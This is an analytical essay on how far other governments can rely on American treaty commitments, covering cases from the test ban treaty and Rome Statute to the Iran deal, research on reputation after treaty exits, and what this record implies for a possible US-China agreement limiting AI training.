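By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, Russian officials presented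 the decision as a response to the United States' failure to ratify for more than two decades.

### Taking back a signature

The United States has used the exit in Article 18 for at least two treaties. Clinton signed the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, on 31 December 2000, the last day on which countries could sign. He said the treaty had serious flaws and that he would not send it to the Senate, or recommend that his successor do so, until other governments had dealt with American concerns. He signed mainly to keep some influence over how the court developed.

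On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told the UN secretary-general that the United States did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and so had no legal obligations from its signature. Three months later George W. Bush signed a law restricting American cooperation with the court.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, followed a similar course. Kerry signed it in September 2013. The next month, fifty senators wrote to Obama to oppose ratification, 16 more than were needed to block it. Obama submitted the treaty to the Senate anyway in December 2016, with about six weeks left in office. Trump announced in April 2019 that he would withdraw the signature, and that July his administration sent the United Nations a letter very similar to Bolton's.

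Clinton's signature on the Rome Statute comes closest to signing a treaty without intending to seek ratification. But he was open about what he was doing, so other governments had no reason to expect early ratification. Obama's submission of the Arms Trade Treaty was also hardly a serious attempt to win Senate approval, though by then he had no realistic way to win it.

Both letters are modest evidence against bad faith. A government that did not care about its obligations could have ignored the signatures, since nobody was likely to enforce them, but the administrations took the step that international law provides. However, that step required only a letter, and it shows how little protection a signature gives once a new president dislikes the treaty.

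### When domestic law is no excuse

A government that has signed a treaty subject to ratification may lawfully decide not to join, and the Senate's refusal is a sufficient reason. After ratification, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform the treaty. The United States therefore cannot excuse a breach by pointing to a hostile Congress, a court ruling or an uncooperative state government, even if one of these caused it.

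The dispute behind *Medellín v. Texas* shows the difference between institutional constraint and bad faith. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated a ratified treaty on consular relations by failing to tell dozens of Mexicans facing serious criminal charges that they could contact their consulate. The court ordered a review of 51 cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that neither the judgment nor his order bound them without a statute. Congress did not pass one, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

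Bush had made a real attempt to comply, which fits an explanation of institutional constraint, but within days of his order he also withdrew the United States from the protocol that had let the international court hear the case. Neither step helped the United States legally, and in 2009 the court unanimously held that the execution had breached the court's order to prevent it.

Article 46 deals with a different excuse, that a leader had no constitutional power to accept an agreement. A state can escape the agreement on this ground only if the violation concerned a fundamentally important rule and was "manifest", meaning obvious to any government acting normally and in good faith.

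Courts do not easily accept a country's own ratification rules as grounds for invalidating an international commitment. In 2002, the International Court of Justice rejected Nigeria's argument that a border declaration its head of state had signed in 1975 was invalid because the country's military council had not ratified it. The court held that governments have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional rules.

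A president who ratified a treaty just after the Senate had rejected it might commit a manifest violation, since the two-thirds rule is so well known. But the United States would have great difficulty disowning an executive agreement as unconstitutional because it arguably should have gone to the Senate. American lawyers have disagreed for eighty years about which agreements need a two-thirds vote, so a foreign government can hardly be expected to know. The United States seldom needs to make this argument, because presidents can withdraw instead.

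### Where the constraint reading falls short

Many American refusals reflect a preference for freedom of action that easier Senate rules would not have changed. George W. Bush rejected the test ban treaty and the Rome Statute on his own judgement. In 1999, Republican senators who were content with a moratorium on testing opposed a permanent promise not to test. DiNanno welcomed the expiry of New START in February 2026 as "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", although the treaty had limited Russia equally.

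Defenders of the American record can reply that an open preference is not bad faith. Bush never signed the agreements he rejected, and New START ended on schedule. This is a fair answer to the charge of deceit, but defenders who give it concede that institutions did not cause these outcomes. Institutional constraint explains why Clinton could not ratify the test ban treaty, but several of his successors did not want to ratify it.

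A hard-to-please Senate can also help American negotiators. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain strength by having less freedom to concede. Putnam applies the same logic to the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when American officials repeatedly warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

That warning was accurate, since the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties by 68 to 32, one vote more than it needed. Schelling's argument depends on the constraint being real and visible, because an invented one would soon stop working. He also warned that a negotiator who cannot make concessions may end up with no agreement.

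The Law of the Sea Convention is a more troubling example. Reagan refused to sign it in 1982 because of its rules on deep-sea mining. Other governments agreed to change those rules in 1994, largely to satisfy Washington, and Clinton signed the revised arrangement. But the Senate never voted on it, so those governments made concessions without getting the American participation they sought.

The United States has not accepted the convention's obligations, but it still benefits from having the revised rules as a model for how the world should manage the seabed. Nothing suggests that Clinton planned this. A country can therefore gain from its own institutional constraint even if nobody acts in bad faith, and it then has less reason to remove the constraint.

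Critics also point out that presidents often choose a weaker form of agreement than they need to. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris climate talks, American negotiators insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in a clause on developed countries' emissions targets. That wording kept the targets nonbinding, and that year's Iran deal was nonbinding in its entirety.

In both cases the other governments knew what they were getting, and the Senate would probably not have approved a binding version. Governments can also keep commitments that are not binding. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and the United States carried them out. DiNanno, who had an interest in making the comparison, cited the cuts to show that Washington kept its word while Moscow did not.

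Still, choosing a weak form of commitment makes it harder to check a president's claim that the Senate was the constraint. If the president never submits a treaty, there is no Senate vote to examine, and outsiders have to guess whether the Senate would have rejected it or the president preferred a commitment that was easy to leave.

### What matters to a partner

A government deciding whether to make a deal with the United States may care less about blame than about the chance of getting what it was promised. That chance depends on how likely the agreement is to win whatever approval it needs, and how likely later presidents are to keep it. If each probability is 80%, the chance that the agreement is both approved and kept is only 64%, even if every official involved is sincere.

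The required chance of delivery depends on the stakes. Suppose a partner would gain *G* if the United States delivers and lose *L* if the partner performs and the United States does not. The deal is worth making only if the probability of delivery is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, the probability must be above 75%, so the deal in the previous example would be bad. The partner can improve it by reducing *L*, for example by performing in small, reversible steps.

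Knowing the motive still helps a treaty partner estimate the probability of ratification. If the Senate is the real obstacle, the partner can count senators, adjust the terms to win a few more, or wait for a more favorable Senate. None of this would help if the president had no intention of delivering. A partner who mistakes constraint for bad faith may therefore abandon a deal that better terms could have saved, while one who mistakes bad faith for constraint may offer concessions that achieve nothing.

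In much of the American record, a president ended a commitment that he had never supported but a predecessor had made sincerely, which fits neither institutional constraint nor bad faith. The climate exits and Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 Iran deal both follow this pattern. The Iran withdrawal comes closest to breach for convenience, since Iran was keeping to the deal's limits at the time.

| Case | Did the president seek approval? | Later conduct | Best explanation |
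|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty | Clinton did | No nuclear explosion so far | Constraint at first, then changes of preference |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Observed before ratification | Presidents' preferences caused most of the delay |
| SALT II | Yes, then suspended | Observed beyond its planned term | Constraint, then a change of preference |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Yes | Never ratified | Constraint, with some benefit to the United States |
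| Rome Statute | No | Signatory duty ended openly | Preference |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Only in Obama's last weeks | Signatory duty ended openly | Constraint, then a change of preference |
| Consular relations treaty | Already ratified | Breached despite the president's order | Constraint, but no legal excuse |
| Paris Agreement | No | Left twice | Changes of preference |
| 2015 Iran deal | Not as a treaty | Left while Iran was complying | Change of preference, closest to bad faith |

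## What other governments conclude from the American record

A government deciding whether to rely on an American promise can look at how the president made it and at what happened to earlier ones. Some political scientists think a difficult Senate vote makes a promise more believable. Others think the vote offers little reassurance because the two parties now reverse each other's decisions so readily. Sceptics doubt that governments give much weight to past conduct.

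### The Senate vote as a signal

Presidents can usually make an executive agreement instead of seeking a two-thirds Senate vote. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that they seek the vote to show other governments that they intend to comply. Seeking it takes time and political effort, which a president who expected to break the agreement would be less willing to spend.

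Suppose a believed promise is worth *V* to a president who means to keep it. It is worth a smaller amount, *v*, to one who does not, because the benefits stop once the other side notices the breach. If the political burden of winning Senate approval lies between *v* and *V*, only the sincere president will choose a treaty, and other governments can infer sincerity from that choice. But if polarization pushes the burden above *V*, sincere presidents will use executive agreements too, and other governments can no longer infer anything about sincerity from the absence of a treaty. John Kerry described roughly this situation in 2015 when he explained why the Iran deal was not a treaty.

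Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, takes up the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A leader who sinks costs gives up something now to prove an intention, while one who ties hands makes the promise more damaging to break later. A campaign for Senate ratification mostly sinks costs, since presidents can withdraw from treaties without the Senate's approval. It is therefore good evidence of the current president's intentions but weaker evidence of the next one's. For a promise that has to last decades, a foreign government may learn more from the number of opposition senators who voted yes, because their party will probably hold the White House eventually.

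Divided power could also make commitments credible by making them hard to reverse. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, cites Peter Cowhey's 1993 comparison of Japan and the United States among several works on why democracies tend to be reliable partners. One reason is that checks on the executive discourage abrupt changes. This argument is strongest when several institutions must agree to a reversal, as with a tariff cut that Congress has written into law.

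### When the parties want opposite things

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in a 2018 article that polarization undermines American commitments. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington research institute, he thinks promises to allies and adversaries have become harder to make because policy swings when a new party takes office. A former diplomat who cites Schultz writes in a 2020 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that "commitments expire at the end of each administration".

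Rachel Myrick's 2025 book, *Polarization and International Politics*, explains how polarization might make democracies less reliable allies. According to her summary in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026), democracies have usually kept their commitments because voters and legislatures could hold leaders to account, and polarization weakens both checks. Partisan voters care more about getting the policy they want than about how a president makes or ends an agreement, and a divided Congress is less able to restrain the president.

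Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to invented international crises. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. This suggests that a president who cancels a predecessor's agreement may face little criticism from supporters, though the experiment did not cover treaty withdrawals.

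Friedman (2024) disputes the claim that the old consensus has collapsed, arguing that the parties are fighting over a larger foreign policy agenda than the one they used to share, and that neither has abandoned the long-standing commitments both once supported. The Senate's 95 to 1 vote in 2022 to admit Sweden and Finland to NATO fits this account, and the McCain Institute cites it as evidence of continuing bipartisanship. Myrick also accepts that American parties divide less over foreign policy than parties in South Korea or Israel do.

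After Friedman wrote, Trump decided to leave the UN climate convention, though presidents of both parties had kept the United States in it for more than thirty years. That decision is a clear counterexample, but it does not show that every old commitment is equally at risk. A foreign government should probably ask whether both parties support the particular promise being made, since the general level of polarization is a poor guide to their support.

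### Country, leader or party

How long a broken promise damages a country's credibility depends on whom other governments blame for it. In Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith's theory, reputations belong to leaders. Governments stop cooperating with a leader who cheats and resume once the country replaces that leader. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth cite this work in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018) when they observe that cooperation often resets after a change of leader.

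Renshon and colleagues tested the idea with two online experiments on Americans. In August 2014, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". The researchers randomly varied four facts about the dispute:

- whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises
- whether A had the same leader then
- how much control A's leader had over foreign policy
- which country was militarily stronger

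Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time. A February 2015 experiment used the same design with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, and asked how likely Iran was to back down.

| Result | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of standing firm, if the country had backed down before | 35% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of standing firm, if it had stood firm before | 80% | 66% |
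| Extra effect of past conduct under the same leader, if that leader had little influence | 16 points | 5 points |
| Extra effect of past conduct under the same leader, if that leader had great influence | 24 points | 11 points |

The country largely kept its reputation when its leader changed. In the first experiment, past conduct changed estimates by 35 percentage points even when it had occurred under a different leader. But leaders also had reputations of their own, which mattered more when the leaders controlled policy.

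These numbers do not transfer directly to treaties. The participants were members of the American public rather than foreign officials, and they judged whether a country would stand firm in a military crisis, which is different from keeping an agreement. The experiments' underlying theory, that people attach a reputation to whoever controls the decision, is more useful here. If it is right, foreign governments would be expected to blame treaty withdrawals mainly on presidents, who decide on them almost alone. They would be expected to hold failures of ratification against the country, because the two-thirds rule remains in place when presidents change.

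Danielle Lupton's work suggests that a new leader inherits part of the country's record. Her chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* reports another survey experiment, in which a country's reputation and its interest in a dispute consistently affected how people judged a new leader's resolve. The leader's own statements and behaviour then mattered too.

Reputations might also belong to parties, but neither of the experiments by Renshon and colleagues tested this. They counted everything that survives a change of leader as part of the country, which would usually include the leader's party. Some observers do blame a party, including an American nonproliferation expert quoted in The Strategist's *Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty confirms US foreign policy decay under Trump*, who attributed the withdrawal to a Republican view of international agreements as "a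 stain on our sovereignty".

If party reputations matter, partners should become more cautious when they expect the other party to win the White House. Iran's request for a guarantee about Biden's successors fits this prediction, but it would also make sense if Iran distrusted Trump himself rather than his party.

### What happens after a country leaves a treaty

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, examined whether governments become less willing to join treaties with a country that has left one. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and 572 unilateral exits from them. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave, because one exit can prompt others.

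Schmidt counted how many treaties each government ratified in a year that the departing country had already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined. Schmidt then compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had similar trade, political systems and records of cooperation:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

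The subtraction removes trends that affected both groups, provided that they would otherwise have moved in parallel.

In the seven years starting with a country's exit from a treaty, the treaty's other members joined an average of 7.9% fewer treaties with that country, relative to non-members. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members' behaviour did not change noticeably.

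This result fits poorly with two common theories. If an exit only reflected a change in the country's interests, cooperation should have started to fall beforehand, and in general it did not. If an exit damaged the country's reputation with all governments, non-members should have reacted too, because withdrawals are public. Schmidt concludes that governments learn mainly from how a country has treated them. When Trump left the Iran deal, for example, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull of Australia, which was not a party, expressed regret but remarked that Trump had long promised to do it.

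Cooperation on other subjects fell more when the country leaving a treaty was a major power. It also fell more after exits from economic and security treaties than after exits from human rights and environmental ones. If this pattern holds for the United States, leaving a climate agreement should reduce cooperation on other subjects less than leaving a trade or defence pact would.

Schmidt's results also count against McGillivray and Smith in the dispute over leaders, because the effect differed little between cases with and without a later change of leader. France was an exception. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew it from a NATO agreement on stationing troops, and the other NATO members then joined fewer treaties with France. Cooperation had recovered by 1972, after de Gaulle's death.

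The data stop before the American exits from the Paris Agreement and the Open Skies Treaty, and only nine of the 222 cases involved security treaties. Schmidt also left out bilateral agreements, because the records often do not show which side ended them. A government deciding whether to ratify a treaty with dozens of members has many reasons to join besides its opinion of any one member, so the study could miss a larger effect on direct talks with Washington.

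When a country leaves a treaty, the others often continue without it. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that the remaining members reform the treaty to keep it working, while damaged relations hinder negotiations on other treaties. Von Borzyskowski's research on 532 international organizations found that withdrawals do not generally cause them to dissolve, although the exit of a founding member can hasten dissolution.

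Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, called the American decision to leave the climate convention disappointing but expected, and pointed to new alliances that other countries had formed, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*. The main consequence for the United States may be less say in what those countries decide.

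### Opinion in allied countries

General polls about the United States are a poor measure of trust in its promises, because the answers also reflect opinions of its president and society. Myrick tried to isolate the effect of polarization with an experiment on about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

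Reading about policy disagreement lowered British respondents' ratings of the United States as a reliable future partner by 0.22 points and their support for future agreements with it by 0.18 points. The drop in reliability ratings meant that respondents were 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner. Reading about Americans' dislike of each other had no statistically significant effect. Respondents seem to have worried more about changes in American policy than about this hostility.

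Myrick concludes that polarization does more harm to future partnerships than to confidence in existing security commitments. The figures support this only weakly. Among people who read about policy disagreement, confidence that the United States would defend Britain fell by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be as large as the effect on future agreements.

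Even the control group, on average, rated the United States below the midpoint for keeping its commitments to foreign countries. The study covers one close ally at one point in Trump's first term, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other countries or at other times.

Officials matter more than the public in treaty negotiations, but researchers have studied them less. *U.S. Domestic Polarization and Allied Assurance* (Dodge, 2024) describes an initial attempt to find out how policymakers and experts abroad see American polarization. In a longer study, the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) concludes that polarization appears to weaken allies' belief that the United States has the will to defend them.

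Adversaries may react differently. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang 2024) found no robust evidence that foreign rivals became more hostile to the United States after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. A rival can doubt that Washington will keep an agreement without doubting its military power.

### How the world reacted in 1999

What governments said about the Senate's defeat of the test ban treaty can be compared with what they did over the next quarter of a century. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, collected the first reactions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms-control world upended* reported that China and India promised to continue their moratoriums on testing.

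| Country | Reaction in October 1999 | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy said the world could "only be deeply disturbed" | Stayed in the treaty, which it had already ratified |
| Japan | Foreign minister Yohei Kono called the harm to disarmament "immeasurable" | Stayed in the treaty, which it had already ratified |
| India | The analyst Brahma Chellaney declared the treaty dead and said "India can just relax now" | Has not tested since 1998 and has never signed |
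| China | Expressed "profound regret" and promised to speed up ratification | Has not ratified; denies an American charge that it tested in 2020 |
| Russia | Called the vote "a serious blow" and promised to speed up ratification | Ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 |

Commentators disagreed about whether to blame the vote on the United States as a whole or on its party politics. Brazilian editorials doubted America's "capacity to honor its international commitments". Malaysia's New Straits Times rejected the idea that the vote was a Republican ploy and argued that the two parties hardly differed on foreign policy. The Japan Times, however, blamed "petty partisan squabbles".

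The worst predictions did not come true. Ten more of the 44 countries whose ratification the treaty requires, including Russia, ratified it after the vote, although a Singapore newspaper had warned that the treaty could unravel. North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since the vote. But the vote did ease the pressure on India to sign, as Chellaney had predicted.

The ratifications of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that followed the Senate's 1999 rejection are weak evidence that the rejection did little harm. Most of the countries that ratified after 1999 had no nuclear weapons programme, so they gave up little, and nobody knows whether India or China would have joined if the Senate had approved the treaty. Russia also cited the American failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification in 2023, which shows that a government can use another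 country's unfulfilled commitment many years later, when its own interests change.

### Do governments judge the past at all?

Sceptics would expect this gap between angry statements and modest changes in policy. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge an opponent's resolve by its present power and interests, not its past actions. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had already found in 1977 much evidence that leaders worry about their own reputations, but little evidence that they infer an opponent's resolve from its conduct in earlier crises.

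Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996, on psychological grounds, that a reputation forms only when observers attribute a country's action to its character rather than its circumstances. Foreign governments that blamed the Senate for Clinton's failure should therefore not have concluded that the United States was dishonest. But they could still expect the Senate to block the next treaty, because circumstances that persist for decades are as useful for prediction as character.

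Renshon and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the historical evidence against reputation:

- Officials may not write down assumptions that everyone in the room shares.
- Past conduct may shape their beliefs about a country's interests, so a historian who finds them discussing interests has not ruled out reputation.
- Governments choose which disputes to enter partly on the basis of reputation, which hides its effect in the disputes that do occur.

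A reviewer in an RJISSF roundtable on Lupton's book, part of a series on international security scholarship, calls the debate unresolved.

Most of this argument concerns military crises, in which a government can assess an opponent's forces and what the opponent stands to lose. Present interests are less useful for predicting whether a long agreement will last, because the partner has to guess what a president not yet elected will want. How earlier presidents treated their predecessors' agreements is among the few guides available, so reputation may matter more for treaties than Press's findings suggest.

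Reputation may also affect the terms of an agreement more than whether governments negotiate at all. Iran kept bargaining with Washington after 2018 but asked for more of its benefits in advance. Neither Schmidt's counts of ratifications nor the record of nuclear testing since 1999 would show such a change. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the guarantees, payments and exit clauses that governments demand before and after an American reversal.

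## What the record means for an American commitment on AI

The United States has accepted no binding international limit on the development of AI. It has signed but not ratified one convention on AI, and in 2026 it reached several looser understandings with China. The Senate has not voted on any of these. A government that wants more from Washington, such as a joint limit on training the most powerful models, will face the same difficulties that arose with the test ban treaty and the Iran deals, probably with less time to solve them.

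### What Washington has promised so far

The convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization that includes nearly every European country. The United States is not a member, but Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists it among the first signatories in September 2024. Countries that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it would hardly affect the training of new models.

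The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In mid-June the official Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still gave no date for its entry into force. No president appears to have sent the convention to the Senate. As long as the United States remains a signatory, it has a duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose, but that purpose is so broad that few single acts could defeat it.

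The understandings with China are less formal. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, points out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country's policy depended on the other's. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from groups outside government control. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that they would hold a dialogue.

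The United States and China named their AI dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

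Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would allow a machine to choose targets once a human had started the operation, while the first apparently would not.

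China's account was again less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has published a text or explained how the arrangement will work.

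The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than the nonbinding instruments that presidents have used before, which were at least written down. Without agreed wording, nobody can check whether a later president is keeping to it. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees can demand the text of a nonbinding instrument, but here there may be no text to send. The two presidents could still write something down when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

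### What senators want

The day before the September summit, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump in support of talks with China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes their aim as a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. They wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification" that each side was complying. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

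Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had gone further nine days earlier by urging Trump to negotiate a comprehensive AI treaty. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) quotes him comparing it to the arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s. If he meant the INF Treaty, the comparison is relevant both to winning Senate approval and to keeping the commitment afterward. That treaty won 93 votes in the Senate, but Trump left it 31 years later without asking the Senate.

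Trump himself seemed unreceptive. He had just rejected limits on AI development in a speech at the United Nations, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article.

Republican senators have mostly backed Trump's talks with Xi while stressing competition. *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (IANS, 2026) reports that Steve Daines of Montana welcomed constructive engagement but insisted that the United States must keep its lead in AI. It also reports that John Barrasso, the Republican whip, defended Trump's approach and said that America could not let China "steal our best ideas and newest technology". Neither ruled out an agreement. But a senator who supports talks because they steady relations with China may still oppose a deal that slows American companies.

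The two parties have agreed more easily on restricting China than on accepting limits jointly with it. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two bills with support from both parties. One bill, from Tom Cotton, who organized the 2015 letter to Iran's leaders, would have exporters build location tracking into advanced AI chips. A House committee approved a version of it 42 to 0. The other, backed by Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, would keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese factories.

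Democratic support for an AI agreement is also conditional. Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls, and Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with Beijing. If Trump offered China better chips in return for a limit on training, he could lose the support of Democrats who favour the limit.

The November 2026 elections settled who will sit in the Senate from January 2027, but a treaty will still need a two-thirds vote. Even if every Republican senator supported an AI treaty, Trump would need 12 more votes if Republicans hold 55 seats, and 22 more if they hold 45. Signatories of the September letter who are still in office could supply most of these votes.

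A Republican president would struggle most to keep Republicans together. A Democratic president would first have to win some over, since none of the 17 signatories was a Republican. This fits the older pattern in arms control, in which most of the important treaties the Senate approved came from Republican administrations. A Republican president who wanted an AI treaty would probably have a better chance than a Democrat with the same text, although the current president has shown little sign of wanting one.

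### Whether to sign anything

The senators assume in their letter that an agreement would be worth having if someone could enforce it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that put some limits on China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on America's. The argument for a binding deal is that each country might hold back only if it expects the other to do the same, and a conversation alone gives it no reason to expect that.

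*AI Dialogue with China*, written for the free-market R Street Institute before the Beijing summit, welcomes talks but urges the United States not to sign anything. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the main naval powers' battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union joined before secretly building one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history. The paper concludes that a limit nobody can verify helps the party that cheats, and that AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage for inspectors to measure.

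The examples are less damaging than they look. The naval treaty required two years' notice, so the other countries had until the end of 1936 to adjust. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the convention did not cause American restraint. R Street's point about measurement is stronger, though proponents of a limit can point to the computing power used to train a model as a possible measure. The argument depends more on whether outsiders can measure that reliably than on either historical case.

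R Street also assumes that the United States would be the party that kept its word. A Chinese official who had watched the United States withdraw from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement could write much the same article with the countries reversed.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose something more modest than a treaty or a crisis agreement. Government experts from both countries would meet regularly to compare how they test models and to reduce a short list of risks, such as AI-assisted hacking and help with making weapons. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to mean that each government would adopt safety measures because it found them useful, whatever the other did. Export controls would stay off the agenda.

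Parallel action largely avoids the credibility problem. If China tests its models more carefully for its own reasons, it loses little when a new American president stops testing. But because parallel action relies on each country's own reasons to act, it cannot produce sacrifices that make sense only if both sides make them, such as a training limit. The Brookings plan suits risks that each country would want to reduce on its own, and it could build the technical contacts that a harder agreement would need.

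Those contacts are still limited. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts to its 2024 meeting with China in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. R Street also complained that Beijing sent diplomats to its talks with the Biden administration, and thought the Trump administration was making a similar mistake by putting the Treasury in charge.

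### One limit in four forms

Suppose that in March 2027 Trump and Xi agree to limit the computing power that anyone in either country may use to train a single AI model. The limit lasts five years, and inspectors may visit large data centres. The agreement resembles a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) starts from that proposal to study how such an agreement should end.

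| Form | Votes needed | Time from signing | Force inside the United States | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators if all vote, then probably both houses for a statute | Over 8 months at New START's pace, often years | Little until Congress passes the statute | The president, after notice |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A House majority and, in practice, 60 senators | About 4 months at SALT I's pace, longer if contested | Strong, if the approving law contains the limit | Probably the president, but only Congress can repeal the law |
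| Sole executive agreement | None | Days | Whatever existing statutes allow | The president, after any notice period |
| Nonbinding instrument | None | The same day | Whatever existing statutes allow, plus voluntary cooperation | The president, immediately |

Most arms control treaties limit things that governments own. In the United States, private companies train most leading AI models, so an AI treaty would have to limit what those companies do, and it would probably need a statute to do that. A president who chose a treaty would therefore need 67 senators to approve it, and then the House and 60 senators to pass the law. If the law failed, the United States would be bound to China by a limit it could not enforce at home.

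A congressional-executive agreement would let Congress approve the agreement and enact the training limit, with penalties, in one vote. If a later president withdrew, American companies would still be subject to the limit until Congress repealed it, unless the act tied the limit to the agreement. This would give China more assurance than a similar act on missiles, because a president commands the missiles, while a company would have to consider the courts as well as the White House.

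Such a law would still leave gaps. A president who disliked it could neglect to enforce it. It might not cover models that the armed forces or intelligence agencies trained in secret, and China would probably worry about those most. If the limit did cover the military's models, the 1961 statute on arms limits might also apply, though it is debatable whether an AI model counts as a weapon under it. Either a treaty or the approving act would satisfy that statute.

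Under a sole executive agreement, the president would need an existing law that allowed the government to restrict training. Existing laws can be powerful. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company responded by taking the publicly available one off the market. By mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander report, the government had lifted the controls on that model. The episode shows that an administration can quickly act against a company and quickly reverse itself. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and they give the president no obvious power to cap what a company trains in the United States for its own use.

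A president who imposed the cap without a statute would risk losing in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, even though he argued that the Korean War required it.

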